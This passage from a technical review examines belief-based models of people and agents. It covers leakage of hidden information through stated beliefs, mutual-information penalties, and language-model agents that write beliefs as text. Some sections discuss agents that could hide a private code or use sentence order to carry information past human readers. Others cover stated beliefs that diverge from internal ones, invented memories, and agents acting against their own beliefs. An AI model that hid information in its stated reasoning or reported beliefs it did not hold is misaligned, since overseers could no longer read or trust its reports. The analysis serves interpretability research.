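Beliefs are harder. The researchers suggest looking for people who change their routes only after an operator announces a disruption, such as a closed station, which suggests they now believe the station is closed. Any one person may have changed route for another reason, so the researchers expect the signal to be more useful across many people. An announcement also shows only when people could have learned of the closure, much as the experimental conditions in the rescue game show only what the players were told. People who still walk to the closed station may be more informative,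 because they seem to believe, wrongly, that it is open.

Edit tests could then replace a check against true beliefs. A researcher would mark the station as closed in the model's belief and compare the change in predicted routes with the change in travellers' actual routes after the real announcement. This would test the model's predictions for a group of travellers, but would not show what any one of them believed. If conditions changed during a journey, the belief head would also have to update its output after each new observation, as the stage m does.

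### Privacy

Success with real data would create a new risk. Doering and colleagues warn that companies and governments already collect location records on a large scale, and that a model of beliefs and desires could let them predict dissent or ill health without a person's knowledge or consent. Before anyone uses such a model, they want an assessment of whether its predictions could harm someone, whether that person could challenge the predictions, and whether people know the inference may be taking place. Even a wrong prediction could cause harm. The researchers think the models are best suited to limited uses that help the people being modelled, such as estimating how many more passengers would take the subway if they believed it was safe, or letting a robot infer someone's goal so it can help.

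They also write that the EU's AI Act bans systems that infer "emotional or mental state information" at work and in education. The ban is narrower, because the text quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* covers systems that infer emotions and makes exceptions for medical and safety reasons. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, the ban applies only if the system is used specifically to infer emotions. It has been in force since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

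The ban would probably not apply to BDIBottleneck, even if an employer used it on staff, because a belief that a café is closed is not an emotion. Inferring someone's mood from her movements might also fall outside the ban. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* lists inferring emotions from written text, without biometric data, as an example of what the ban does not cover, and an ordinary location record may not count as biometric data either.

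## When information leaks past the stated beliefs

A belief output can be accurate and still not explain a decision, because other information can reach the action stage in two ways. First, the belief output itself can carry it, as when the number for "door locked" also encodes something else. Researchers call this leakage. Second, the information can pass through a side channel, such as the current path in BDIBottleneck or a residual, which is an unnamed vector that later stages receive alongside the beliefs. Some researchers call this leakage too.

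### A second message inside a belief

Suppose a rescue robot must turn left if the last victim is in the storeroom and right if she is in the office. Its action stage receives only one belief, the probability that a door is locked, because the designer forgot to list the victim's location. The two locations are equally likely whether or not the door is locked. If we train the stages jointly, the belief stage could learn this code:

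| | Victim in storeroom | Victim in office |
|---|---|---|
| Door locked | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| Door unlocked | 0.07 | 0.27 |

If anything above 0.5 counts as "locked", every value is correct. But a flexible action stage can also read the victim's location from the number and always make the correct turn. A person who sees 0.73 would think the robot has some doubt about the door, when the number means "locked, storeroom". If she corrects it to 1, she moves it towards the code for the office, and the robot may turn the wrong way.

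Training favours the code because it lowers the total error. Without the victim's location, the action stage can do no better than 50–50, which gives an error of −log 0.5 = 0.69. The code removes this error but raises the average belief error to 0.19, from the 0.07 that the stage would get by always answering 0.93 or 0.07. If the designer multiplies the belief error by λ, as in joint training, the code lowers the total unless λ is above about 5.7. A finer code adds even less belief error. If it uses 0.98 and 0.99 for a locked door and 0.01 and 0.02 for an unlocked one, it lowers the total unless λ is above about 137.

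Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines this kind of leakage using mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. A concept's output leaks information about the final answer Y if

I(output; Y) > I(true concept; Y).

In the example, the true state of the door gives no information about the correct turn, but the output gives one bit, which is enough to determine the turn. An output can also leak information about another concept in this way.

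### Why designers add a residual

The code was useful only because the list of beliefs was too short, as most lists are. In one test from *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues, 2023), a network had to identify 100 kinds of object through a bottleneck of 20 broad categories. Each category contains five kinds, so even knowing the category perfectly would give the right answer only 20% of the time. The network's accuracy was 11%, and adding a residual raised it to 60%.

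But a residual can also contain the same information as the beliefs. Later stages can then get everything they need from the residual and ignore the beliefs, which is another form of collapse.

### Agents that predict each other's beliefs

Two years after the rescue-game pipeline, Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried to prevent this in agents that learn from reward. These agents act for themselves, and the simulator labels their beliefs with the true state of the world. One network turns an agent's observation into a belief vector b, and another turns it into a residual z. The rest of the agent chooses an action from b and z, with no separate intent stage. Training minimises

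α L_PPO + β L_belief + γ L_residual.

L_PPO is the loss function of PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. L_belief measures how far the beliefs are from their labels, and L_residual penalises mutual information between the beliefs and the residual.

Mutual information is hard to compute for vectors like these, so the researchers minimise an upper bound from *CLUB* (2020):

I(B; Z) ≤ E_{p(b,z)}[log p(z | b)] − E_{p(b)}E_{p(z)}[log p(z | b)].

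The first term is the average log-probability of a residual given the belief from the same moment. The second is the same average, but with each residual paired with a randomly chosen belief. If beliefs don't help predict residuals, the two terms are equal and the bound is zero. Suppose a door is locked half the time, and the residual is a single bit that matches the belief 90% of the time. The first term is −0.325 and the second is −1.204, so the bound is 0.879, while the true mutual information is 0.368.

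The true p(z | b) is unknown, so a separate network learns to estimate it during training. The agent learns to produce residuals that this network can't predict from the beliefs. If the network fails to learn a pattern, the penalty can fail to account for it.

Oguntola and colleagues also prevent the reward from changing the belief network, which learns only from its labels. This blocks the route by which the robot's belief stage learned its code, since that code came from the error in the final action. It also prevents agents from learning to state false beliefs for gain, which matters because they can earn reward by predicting each other's beliefs:

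reward = task reward − w × average error in predicting the others' beliefs.

The weight w sets how much this counts. Using a reward instead of an ordinary training error encourages agents to seek situations where they can find out what others believe, for example by watching them.

The researchers tested this in a game of deception with two landmarks, one of which is the target. A team of two agents tries to get close to the target while keeping an adversary away from it. Neither side starts out knowing which landmark is the target. The team can work it out from a signal that combines its members' distances from the target, weighted by random coefficients, but the adversary has to infer it from the team's movements. Each agent has labelled beliefs about which landmark is the target and what the coefficients are.

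| Version | Team's reward | Adversary's reward |
|---|---|---|
| No beliefs | 1.889 | −15.32 |
| Beliefs for all agents | 2.209 | −15.17 |
| Beliefs, and the team is rewarded for predicting beliefs | 2.760 | −17.78 |
| Beliefs, and the adversary is rewarded for predicting beliefs | 1.636 | −14.01 |

The prediction reward helped whichever side received it and hurt the other. Oguntola and colleagues call these results preliminary, as they come from five training runs per version in one simple environment. The team's result rose from 2.209 to 2.760, with reported variances of 0.11 and 0.44. If these variances describe the spread between runs, the gain of 0.55 is 1.7 times its standard error and could be due to chance. The evidence for the adversary's loss of 2.61 in the same comparison is much stronger, because that loss is more than seven times its standard error.

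They did not measure whether the beliefs explained the actions. They reported no belief accuracy, leakage estimate or edit tests, and they did not train a version without the penalty. The rise from 1.889 to 2.209 might come from the extra information in the labels, even if the agents made little use of the stated beliefs. Agents that had beliefs but no prediction reward moved much like those without beliefs.

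### What the penalty achieves

Zabounidis and colleagues, from the same group, tested the penalty on image networks later that year. They replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, then with those of a randomly chosen image. Finally, they randomised the residual instead of changing the concepts. The table shows how accurately the networks identified 200 bird species.

| Network | No edit | True concepts | Another image's concepts | Random residual |
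|---|---|---|---|---|
| No residual | 75% | 99% | 2% | – |
| Residual, no penalty | 79% | 93% | 75% | 4% |
| Residual with whitening | 79% | 96% | 60% | 22% |
| Residual with mutual-information penalty | 76% | 96% | 19% | 44% |

Without a penalty, giving the network another bird's concepts lowered its accuracy by only 4 points, so it was relying mostly on the residual. A test that used only true concepts would not have revealed this, because they raised accuracy from 79% to 93%. The mutual-information penalty may have worked better than whitening because whitening removes only linear correlations, while the penalty also covers other kinds of dependence. But the penalised network still got 19% right with the wrong concepts, far above the 2% of the network without a residual. With noisier labels taken from individual photos, it still got 54% right with the wrong concepts.

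### Can leakage be harmless?

Almudévar and colleagues, who see leakage as a flaw in the basic design, add a penalty for each unit:

KL(p(zⱼ | x) ‖ q(zⱼ | cⱼ)).

This is small only if the unit's output zⱼ depends on the input x through the concept cⱼ alone. Minimizing it would push the robot's 0.73 and 0.93 together, since both mean "locked", and the robot would again have to guess which way to turn.

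Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, instead penalise all the information that the concept layer keeps about the input, while preserving what helps predict the answer. They report that this improves accuracy and the response to edits. However, the robot's code might remain despite this penalty, because the victim's location helps predict the turn.

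Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake, because a network that uses only an incomplete list of concepts will be inaccurate and few people will want it. He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions, sufficiency and localisation. Sufficiency means that the extra information covers everything relevant to the answer that the concepts leave out. Localisation means that each concept's contribution to the answer stays in the part of the output that an edit to that concept changes.

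To encourage sufficiency and localisation, he adds a term to the training error that measures how wrong the answer is when every predicted concept is replaced with its true value. He proves that, under idealised assumptions, minimising this term maximises sufficiency. He has no proof for localisation, but expects it to follow because networks tend to learn the simplest solution.

He tested this on the bird task with only 22 concepts. A leaky network, which had 500 unnamed units alongside the concepts, identified 73.3% of birds, compared with 47.6% for a strict network whose two stages were trained independently. The two predicted the concepts almost equally well, and the leaky one responded better to corrections. For each species, he then checked which five inputs had the largest weights in each network's final stage. On average, the leaky and strict networks shared 4.31 of the five, almost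 as many as the 4.45 shared by two strict networks trained from different starting weights. Without the extra training term, the overlap was only 2.01.

This shows that a leaky network can respond well to corrections, but the weights are weaker evidence that it reasons like the strict one. In BDIBottleneck, the weights made beliefs look much more important than they were. The 500 unnamed units could also have a large combined effect even if none ranks in the top five.

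Verghese and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, later proved that his two conditions do not guarantee safe edits. Even if localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds arbitrarily closely, correcting a concept can increase the error by any amount. For example, an action stage might learn to reverse a belief whenever the residual indicates that the belief is probably wrong. If a person then corrects the belief but the residual stays the same, the action stage reverses the corrected value.

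They also ran simulations with five named concepts and between two and fifteen hidden ones. When the model had no training for edits, 84% of the possible orders of correcting the concepts made the answer worse at some point than it was with no corrections. But this figure counts even tiny increases in error. On the bird task, the worst increase averaged only 0.0054 before they added their penalty for harmful corrections, and 0.0004 afterwards.

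### Where the extra accuracy comes from

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, examined the bird dataset that most of these experiments use. They trained classifiers on the concepts that human annotators had marked in each photo, and the best one identified only 37.5% of birds, while published concept networks often exceed 70%. The annotations are noisy, so 37.5% isn't a strict limit, but the gap is large enough to need an explanation.

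Much of the leakage comes from the labels. Koh and colleagues replaced the annotations for individual photos with a majority vote for each species, so every photo of a species has the same list of concepts. These lists agree with the original annotations only about 82% of the time. A network can therefore predict the labels best by recognising the species and reproducing its list, including features that aren't visible in the photo.

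Saralajew and colleagues then compared an ordinary concept bottleneck with a concept embedding model, which represents each concept as a vector but shows the user a single score for it. They tested how much of each network's accuracy they could recover from its concept scores alone.

| Network and labels | Network's own accuracy | From its scores | From its scores rounded to yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
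| Embedding model, photo labels | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |
| Ordinary bottleneck, photo labels | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| Embedding model, species labels | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| Ordinary bottleneck, species labels | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |

With photo labels, the embedding model lost 15 points when the classifier saw only its scores, and another 13 when the scores were rounded. With species labels, rounding made almost no difference, because the pattern of yes and no answers was enough to identify most species.

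Stopping the final error from changing the concepts, as Oguntola and colleagues did with beliefs, does not remove this kind of leakage. Saralajew and colleagues trained a network on species-level concept labels alone, and its scores still identified 72% of birds. The figure fell to 43% when each score could depend only on a 33-by-33-pixel patch. Even then, the network often used the bird's head to predict concepts about its wings or tail.

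These findings weaken the evidence that leakage is benign, because Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments also used species-level labels. Correcting a concept in this dataset reveals something about the species even if the feature isn't visible. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) found in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* that a simple classifier given the true values of 22 such concepts identified 84.9% of birds. The knowledge labels in the rescue game have a similar weakness, because all players in an experimental condition share them. Saralajew and colleagues don't want to remove all leakage either, but they argue that researchers should find out where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting the concepts.

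### Choosing how much to allow

Rounding every belief to yes or no would destroy the robot's code, since 0.73 and 0.93 would both become 1. It would also remove real uncertainty, such as a player's 50–50 belief about which room holds the victim. Accuracy can also fall a lot if the list of concepts is short. On a task with 50 kinds of animal and nine concepts, Marcou and colleagues got 68.2% accuracy with rounded concepts and 92.5% with an ordinary network.

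Independent training keeps the probabilities but trains the action stage only on true beliefs, so that stage never learns to use extra information encoded in the probabilities. The designer needs labels for the true beliefs, and the action stage can't learn to compensate for the belief stage's usual mistakes. If the beliefs omit something important, accuracy falls here too, as it did for the strict bird network.

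A penalised residual can supply the missing information, but in tests by Zabounidis and colleagues, the mutual-information penalty lowered accuracy from 79% to 76% on birds and from 72% to 67% on knee X-rays. Making the residual completely independent of the stated beliefs may also be the wrong aim, because a residual that contains the robot's planned route should change when someone corrects the belief about a door on that route.

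Marcou and colleagues model the concepts and the residual as a joint normal distribution. If a concept's score has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with a residual score, raising the concept's score by 2 raises the expected residual score by 1. On the bird task with 22 concepts, this network identified 68.2% of birds before any corrections and over 90% after all of them. But when they enlarged the residual to 500 numbers and left out the training term for corrected concepts, corrections had almost no effect.

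Accepting leakage makes most sense when accurate forecasts matter more than explanations. The designer can train the system to respond well to corrections, and can replace the stated beliefs with random ones to measure how much the system depends on them. Accepting leakage is a poor choice if a teammate will use the stated belief to decide whether to warn a player about rubble, because the teammate needs that belief to be right.

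The hand-written belief stage in the 2021 pipeline avoids learned codes because training can't change its output. Its probabilities also show how long ago the player saw each cell, since they fade over time, but anyone can learn from the rule how to read this extra information.

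## Language model agents that write their beliefs down

The belief grid in the 2021 pipeline has a clear meaning, but it can record only the kinds of fact that its designers chose to represent. A language model can instead write its belief as ordinary text. Several recent agents keep the belief and action stages of the earlier pipelines, but each stage is now a call to a language model, and the intermediate output is a few sentences. In most of them, the belief is the agent's own, so researchers can check it against the true state of a game.

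### Two calls per step

A language model agent usually keeps its full history in its prompt, including every action it took and every reply it received. In *ABBEL*, Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues (2025) replace the history with a belief that the model rewrites at each step. One call updates the belief, and a second chooses an action from it:

b′ ~ π(· | b, a, o) and a′ ~ π(· | b′).

Here π is the language model, "~" means that the model generates the text on the left, b is the old belief, a is the last action, o is the reply to it, b′ is the new belief and a′ is the next action. Both calls also receive the task instructions. The first call corresponds to m. The second combines g and f, so ABBEL has no separate intent.

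In Wordle, a player has six guesses to find a five-letter word. In one game the word is GUARD. The agent's belief lists C, O, N and Y as excluded and R as included. The agent guesses STARE and learns that S, T and E are absent and that A and R are in the right places. The first call adds S, T and E to the excluded letters and records A in position 3 and R in position 4. The second call receives the updated belief text but none of the earlier guesses.

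ABBEL is a stricter bottleneck than BDIBottleneck because the agent's observations can affect its action only through the belief. This matters because when Lidayan and colleagues gave the second call both the belief and the history, DeepSeek R1 sometimes ignored the belief and worked everything out again from the history.

Words also have two advantages over the outputs of a new network. First, they start with a meaning, because a pretrained language model associates "storeroom" with storerooms. Second, the vocabulary is open, so an agent can write beliefs that the belief grid cannot represent, such as "the last victim is in either the storeroom or the office" or "a beep means that a victim is near".

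### What the agents lose without the history

In theory, an agent needs only a correct belief to act as well as possible. Lidayan and colleagues tested how close three language models come to this without further training, using Wordle, the code-breaking game Mastermind, two question-and-answer guessing games and a customer-service task. Withholding the history lowered success by up to 50% for DeepSeek V3, 58% for DeepSeek R1 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though the loss was small in some tasks.

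The researchers then read the beliefs to find out why. Some omitted useful information, and others contained mistakes in reasoning, such as the assumption that a code can't repeat a digit. R1 also invented past feedback. In one game of Mastermind, the code was 4518. R1 guessed 4517 and learned that three digits were exactly right. Three of the codes in its belief fit this reply: 4518, 4527 and 4537. But R1's reasoning cited feedback on a guess it had never made, and its new belief dropped 4518, the correct code. An agent with the full history could have caught the mistake. Without that history, an agent can recover only when later feedback contradicts the belief, and by then it may have too few guesses left.

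A readable belief can also be badly wrong. In one guessing game where the answer was "waistcoat", R1's belief after 15 questions described a strapless bridal top, and Gemini's described a short-sleeved shirt for wearing with a tuxedo. The text shows that both agents were far from the answer, but not whether they had reasoned badly or received misleading answers from the language model they were questioning. Gemini's belief also contained a plan to stop asking about pleats and ask about embroidery, which is a mild form of collapse.

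### Why a reward for the outcome is weak supervision

Lidayan and colleagues next trained smaller models with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model attempts each task more than once, here twice. GRPO then makes all the text from the better attempt more likely and all the text from the worse attempt less likely.

Suppose the agent finds a code in five guesses despite a false belief that happened to do no harm. On a second attempt, its beliefs are all correct, but it guesses unluckily and needs eight. Training then reinforces the false belief and discourages the correct ones. Over many games, the agent should win more often when its beliefs are correct, so the reward contains some information about them. But the reward is one number for the whole game, so it can't be used to tell which of a dozen beliefs was at fault.

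Belief grading scores each belief separately. For every update in a game, the model writes an alternative belief from the same starting point. A grader scores both versions, and training favours the better one. If a belief scores badly enough, the grader skips the rest of that game, since later beliefs may be wrong only because they inherited the error.

The first test was Combination Lock, a version of Wordle with three different characters. A program uses the history to work out which characters are still possible in each position. A second language model converts the agent's belief into the same format, and the grade is 1 if the two match exactly and 0 otherwise. The second test was collaborative coding, where the agent can ask a simulated user up to ten questions before writing a short program. The correct belief is hard to define in this task, so the researchers used a more general grader.

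| Version | Wrong attempts at the lock, 7-billion-parameter model | Wrong attempts at the lock, 14-billion-parameter model | Share of coding tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 9.7 | 8.3 | 0.519 |
| Belief only, no grading | 10.8 | 9.8 | 0.455 |
| Belief only, with grading | 9.0 | 8.3 | 0.479 |

In the lock task, grading clearly helped the smaller model, whose improvement from 10.8 to 9.0 is more than four times its standard error. The lead over the full-history version, 9.0 against 9.7, is only about 1.6 times its standard error and could be due to chance. In the coding task, grading closed just over a third of the gap to the full-history version, in half as many training steps. That gain is only 1.2 times its standard error, but the share of programs that passed all ten tests also rose, from 0.314 to 0.356, which is stronger evidence.

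Even the exact grader misses some information. If the agent tries 0, 1, 2, it might learn that 1 and 2 are absent and that 0 is in the code but not in first place. The program then lists 3 to 9 as possible for the first position, and 0 and 3 to 9 for each of the others. A belief with only these lists gets full marks but allows 294 codes, of which only 84 contain the required 0. Separate lists can't record how the positions depend on each other, just as the belief grid can't record how the rooms do.

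### Does the general grader reward truth?

The grader for the coding task measures how well the model can reconstruct the user's latest reply from the new belief:

score(b′) = log π(o | b, a, b′).

Suppose the agent asks about rounding and the user replies "always round down". If the new belief is "round results down", the model might give that reply a probability of 0.6, for a score of −0.51. If the belief is "we discussed rounding", the probability might be 0.1, for a score of −2.30. Lidayan and colleagues describe a cap at −0.9, which would mean that a belief gains nothing by raising the probability above 41%. (Their pseudocode takes the larger of the score and −0.9, which would set a floor instead.)

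By Bayes' rule, the score equals

log π(b′ | b, a, o) − log π(b′ | b, a)

plus a term that doesn't depend on b′. The belief scores well if it is much more likely given the reply than without it. This rewards recoverable information, which is not the same as truth, and the difference shows up in several ways:

- If the user is mistaken, a belief that repeats the mistake can outscore one that corrects it.
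- An invented detail that has nothing to do with the reply lowers both terms equally, so it costs nothing. The grader therefore gives little protection against false memories like R1's.
- The grader also sees the old belief, so the new belief can drop an older fact without losing any score, even though the action call will never see that fact again.
- The same model writes the belief and reconstructs the reply, so a private code would score as well as plain English.

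The reward for passing tests discourages some of these errors, because a program based on a false or incomplete belief is more likely to fail. The beliefs also became longer with grading, and the researchers found more useful information in them. But only the lock's grader checks a belief against a correct answer, which requires a program that can work out that answer.

Because the belief is separate from the reasoning, designers can also penalise its length without discouraging the model from thinking. In a test with 16 questions per task, Lidayan and colleagues penalised the longest belief in each attempt. This more than halved its length and left the number of correct answers almost unchanged, at about 3.4 of 16. But the shorter beliefs are less informative, because they no longer list what the agent has yet to find out. One also seems to name the wrong building, since the question was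 about 200 West Street and the belief was about 110 West 7th Street.

### Words for degrees of certainty

In *Agent-BRACE*, Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026) train one model to write the belief and another to act on it. The belief is a list of short claims, each marked with one of seven levels: confirmed, almost certain, probable, possible, unlikely, doubtful or unknown. These levels show how sure the agent is, which a plain sentence like "the key is in the study" doesn't. The instructions forbid plans and intentions in the belief. The action model receives the goal, the belief and the latest observation, so older observations can reach it only through the belief, while the latest can also influence it directly.

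The action model's reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The belief model's reward is the average of four scores, or 0 if the format is wrong. Another language model gives the first two scores, one for whether the belief includes new facts and drops outdated ones, and one for whether its claims match the true state of the game. The third score is for eventual success. The fourth is for using the seven levels evenly. This is odd because an agent that has seen every room should be sure of most of its claims.

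Singh and colleagues tested two small models on text adventures about finding objects and cooking meals. The table shows the percentage of games won.

| Version | 3-billion-parameter model | 4-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to act from the full history | 58.3 | 74.0 |
| Agent-BRACE | 72.8 | 79.3 |
| Agent-BRACE with only "confirmed" and "unknown" | 68.3 | 65.3 |
| Agent-BRACE with a frozen belief model | 51.3 | 56.7 |
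| Plain summary instead of a belief | 39.4 | 45.3 |

The intermediate levels of certainty helped both models, especially the larger one. Freezing the belief model made performance much worse. Wen and colleagues could freeze their restaurant system's belief trackers because the trackers had already learned from correct labels, but here most of what the belief model learned about the game came from the joint training.

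Better supervision of the beliefs did not always lead to more wins. When Singh and colleagues removed the judge's two scores, the larger model's average fell from 79.3% to 75.3%, but its result on the cooking games rose from 69% to 82%.

The beliefs were also less well calibrated than the paper suggests. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a stated probability and the truth (1 or 0), so lower is better and always answering 50% gives 0.25. Agent-BRACE's score improved from 0.40 to 0.28 over an episode. That is still above the chance level of 0.25, although Singh and colleagues describe it as below.

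Part of the problem may be how words were converted to numbers. The scoring counts "unknown" as a probability of about 0, but the instructions to the model define it as "no evidence". Early on, 68% of the claims marked "unknown" were true, and each of these counts as the largest possible error. At the other end of the scale, at least 95% of the claims marked "confirmed" were true. A designer who chooses ordinary words still has to make sure that they have the same meaning throughout the system, including in the scoring program.

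### Leaving the update to a program

A rule-based belief stage can prevent invented memories. In *Belief-State Engine*, Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) use a program to update the probability of every possible state by Bayes' rule, and the language model receives only these probabilities. The program needs a complete list of states and the probabilities of each observation and each transition between states. They prove that the combined system is a valid belief-based policy, but not that the language model will choose good actions.

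One test is a standard problem called Tiger. A tiger is behind one of two doors, and when the player listens, the sound comes from the correct side 85% of the time. Listening loses 1 point, opening the safe door earns 10, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. After one sound, opening the other door averages 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points, so a good player listens again. A second sound from the same side raises the probability that the tiger is there to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²) = 97%, and opening the other door then averages about 6.7 points.

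With the program's probabilities, GPT-4o listened an average of 1.45 times per game before opening a door, and chose the safe door in 38 of 40 games. When it kept its own belief in text, it opened a door immediately in every game and chose the safe one in 32 of 40. The results were the same when it had no belief. The evidence that the program helps is only suggestive, because GPT-4o won just 21 of 25 games in a repeat with the program.

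In the second test, a simulated attack on a network of six computers, the average score was −2.8 with the program's probabilities and 7.9 with a text belief, but the margins of error were too wide to tell which was better. The paper's abstract describes six comparison methods, ten ablations and gains in both tasks, but Chattopadhayay and Halder ran only two of the comparison methods and three of the ablations, and they acknowledge that the second task shows no clear difference in score. Their best evidence that the language model uses the probabilities comes from one of these ablations. When they stopped the program from learning from sounds, the belief stayed at 50–50, and in 23 of 25 games GPT-4o was still listening when time ran out.

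A program can also maintain a belief that the agent may consult. In *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026) let an agent query a program for the location of an egg and receive a list of possible places with their probabilities. When the agent searches a place and finds no egg, the program sets that place's probability to zero and rescales the rest. The researchers tested three language models on household tasks, school science experiments and a grid world. Agents with access to the belief and a check on whether each action was possible did better than the basic agent in every case.

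On the first two benchmarks, a record of only what the agent had seen helped less than one that also listed where unseen objects might be, so the benefit did not come only from better memory. Adding probabilities to the list was useful when some places were more likely than others. For example, if an object could be in four places with probabilities of 54%, 23%, 14% and 10% (rounded), an agent that searches the most likely places first needs 1.8 searches on average, compared with 2.5 in a random order. In the experiment, agents that saw the probabilities finished tasks sooner than agents that saw only the list, although both completed about as many.

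Part of the gain comes from information the basic agent never had. Kumar and colleagues wrote the belief by hand, using the game's rules about where objects can start. In one task, the egg was in the rubbish bin, but the agent without the belief used up its actions searching shelves and drawers, where the game never puts eggs. The agent with the belief also keeps its history and can choose not to ask, so this design doesn't force its actions to depend on the belief. The researchers say they wanted to find out whether accurate beliefs help, and they leave open how an agent could learn them.

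### Failing to update after an observation

Agents that keep no explicit belief also make mistakes that look like false beliefs. For example, an agent sees a knife on a table and then goes to look for a knife. Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, collected 100 such cases and measured the agent's belief by comparing the strength of its "yes" and "no" answers to a question about the overlooked fact. Before the action that revealed the fact, the agent favoured neither answer. After the action, but before the result arrived, it strongly favoured the wrong one. The result changed this only slightly, and the agent still favoured the wrong answer.

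Wang and colleagues call this belief inertia. The agent's belief was already wrong before the observation, which suggests that its expectation outweighed what it then saw. This is more informative than the wrong belief at the end, which is unsurprising because the researchers chose cases in which the agent had overlooked something. When they added a description of the true state to the prompt, the beliefs became correct and the agents completed more of these tasks.

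Their remedy is to have the agent write down what it expected, compare this with what it observed, and rewrite its belief. Results improved in all the settings they report, but by very different amounts. On unfamiliar household tasks, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO went from 70.8% to 79.1%. The much larger DeepSeek V3.2, which they prompted to reason before acting but did not train, went from 47.6% to 49.8%. In the paper's formulas, the model already has the new observation when it writes its expectation, so the expectation may not be a real prediction.

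### Proposing hypotheses about other people

Language models can also help infer what someone wants by doing the part of inverse planning that a researcher normally does by hand. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025), a language model proposes hypotheses about the person and estimates the probability of each action under each hypothesis. A program then combines these estimates using Bayes' rule.

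A test of the combined method used a version of the food-truck problem. A person walks past an open Chinese restaurant and an open Mexican one, finds the Japanese restaurant closed, and goes back to the Chinese one. GPT-4o had proposed 20 hypotheses, which all started with equal probability. The combined method assigned a probability of 48.4% to the best-fitting hypothesis, that the person prefers Japanese food, then Chinese, then Mexican. When GPT-4o judged the same hypotheses directly, it gave this one 1.2%. In a variant where the person could see that the Japanese restaurant was open but still turned back, the combined method gave the same hypothesis 0.3%.

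Having the program do the arithmetic mattered most for weaker models. In a second study with ten routes and seven language models, the method's answers correlated with the ideal ones for every model when the program did the arithmetic. When the language models did it themselves, the correlation was significant only for the three strongest.

On a harder benchmark about people searching for objects in a flat, Gelpí and colleagues raised GPT-4's accuracy at inferring goals from 34.0% to 67.5%, compared with 74.0% for humans. Most of the gain came from questions about people who had just updated their beliefs. When the person had a false belief, which is when a teammate most needs to know what they think, accuracy rose only from 42.7% to 46.6%, compared with 76.7% for humans.

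An open list of hypotheses has its own risks. Bayes' rule assigns probability only to hypotheses on the list, so if the model never generates the true one, the program will assign all the probability to false ones. Gelpí and colleagues also warn that the model may generate stereotypes, which the calculation would then make look objective.

### What ordinary words do not secure

Pretraining gives words their initial meanings, but a reward for the outcome doesn't preserve those meanings. If the same model writes and reads the belief, it can gradually change what "probably" or "north" means without losing any reward. Lidayan and colleagues found that the beliefs stayed readable after training, but the training was short, at no more than 260 steps.

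Text also has more room for leakage than a single number. If a belief lists ten facts, they can appear in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, so the order could carry almost 22 bits of extra information to the action stage even if every sentence is true. Nobody has shown that these agents do this, but if they did, reading the sentences would not reveal it.

The text may also differ from what the model represents internally. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that three open models' internal beliefs can be substantially more accurate than the ones they state, and that their beliefs become less coherent over long interactions. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), however, finds that models' stated probabilities measure their beliefs relatively well, especially in highly capable models. The two findings may be compatible, because the first study used models with at most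 70 billion parameters.

Finally, an agent can state a reasonable belief and then act against it. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) reports that stating a belief improved accuracy in eight of nine settings without training. But the agents gave a final answer on 3 to 68% of the turns where the evidence was insufficient and their own belief named several possible answers. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) sets out to measure this kind of mismatch.

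## Checking that an output means what its label says

No single test shows that a stated belief is accurate, affects the action and means only what its label describes. A reviewer can start with checks that need only the trained system and a record of the true values, then move on to those that require retraining, new data or an estimate of the system's goals.

### Agreement with the true values

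An accuracy score means little unless we know what a model would score without using its input. If 20 of 24 places are open, answering "open" every time scores 83% and detects no false beliefs.

The F1 score for closed places needs a baseline too, and "always closed" is not the strongest one. Doering and colleagues list the places that simulated pedestrians believe are closed in each of the eight belief patterns used to train and test BDIBottleneck. Two places are on the list in three patterns, seven in two patterns, six in one and nine in none. Suppose a model ignores the pedestrian and always reports the nine most frequently listed places as closed. Over the eight patterns it makes 72 such reports, of which 20 are correct, and there are 26 false beliefs to find. If the patterns are equally common, its F1 score is

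2 × 20 / (72 + 26) = 41%.

BDIBottleneck's F1 score on the test data was about 39%. Its training error rewards answering "closed" whenever the probability is above one in six, so a network that had learned only how often each place is closed would report exactly these nine places as closed. The network did learn something about individual pedestrians, though the F1 score provides no evidence of this. For most groups of pedestrians and places, its output leaned further towards "closed" when the belief really was "closed".

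Even a score far above every baseline wouldn't show that later stages use the belief, or that the output contains nothing else.

### Retraining without the output

The next check is to remove the named output, retrain the system and see how much accuracy it loses. A large loss shows that the output carried useful information, but not that the information matched the label. The robot's belief about a locked door would pass this check because it encoded the victim's location.

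A small drop in performance is also ambiguous. Removing the beliefs from BDIBottleneck lowered its score by less than one point, which could mean that the beliefs were poor, that the other inputs contained the same information, or that beliefs rarely affect where people go.

A reviewer can test the meaning more directly by shuffling the belief labels between examples and retraining. The network stays the same size, but the labels become meaningless. If the final predictions are just as good, their accuracy did not depend on what the labels meant. The networks that used random strings of letters as concepts are an extreme case.

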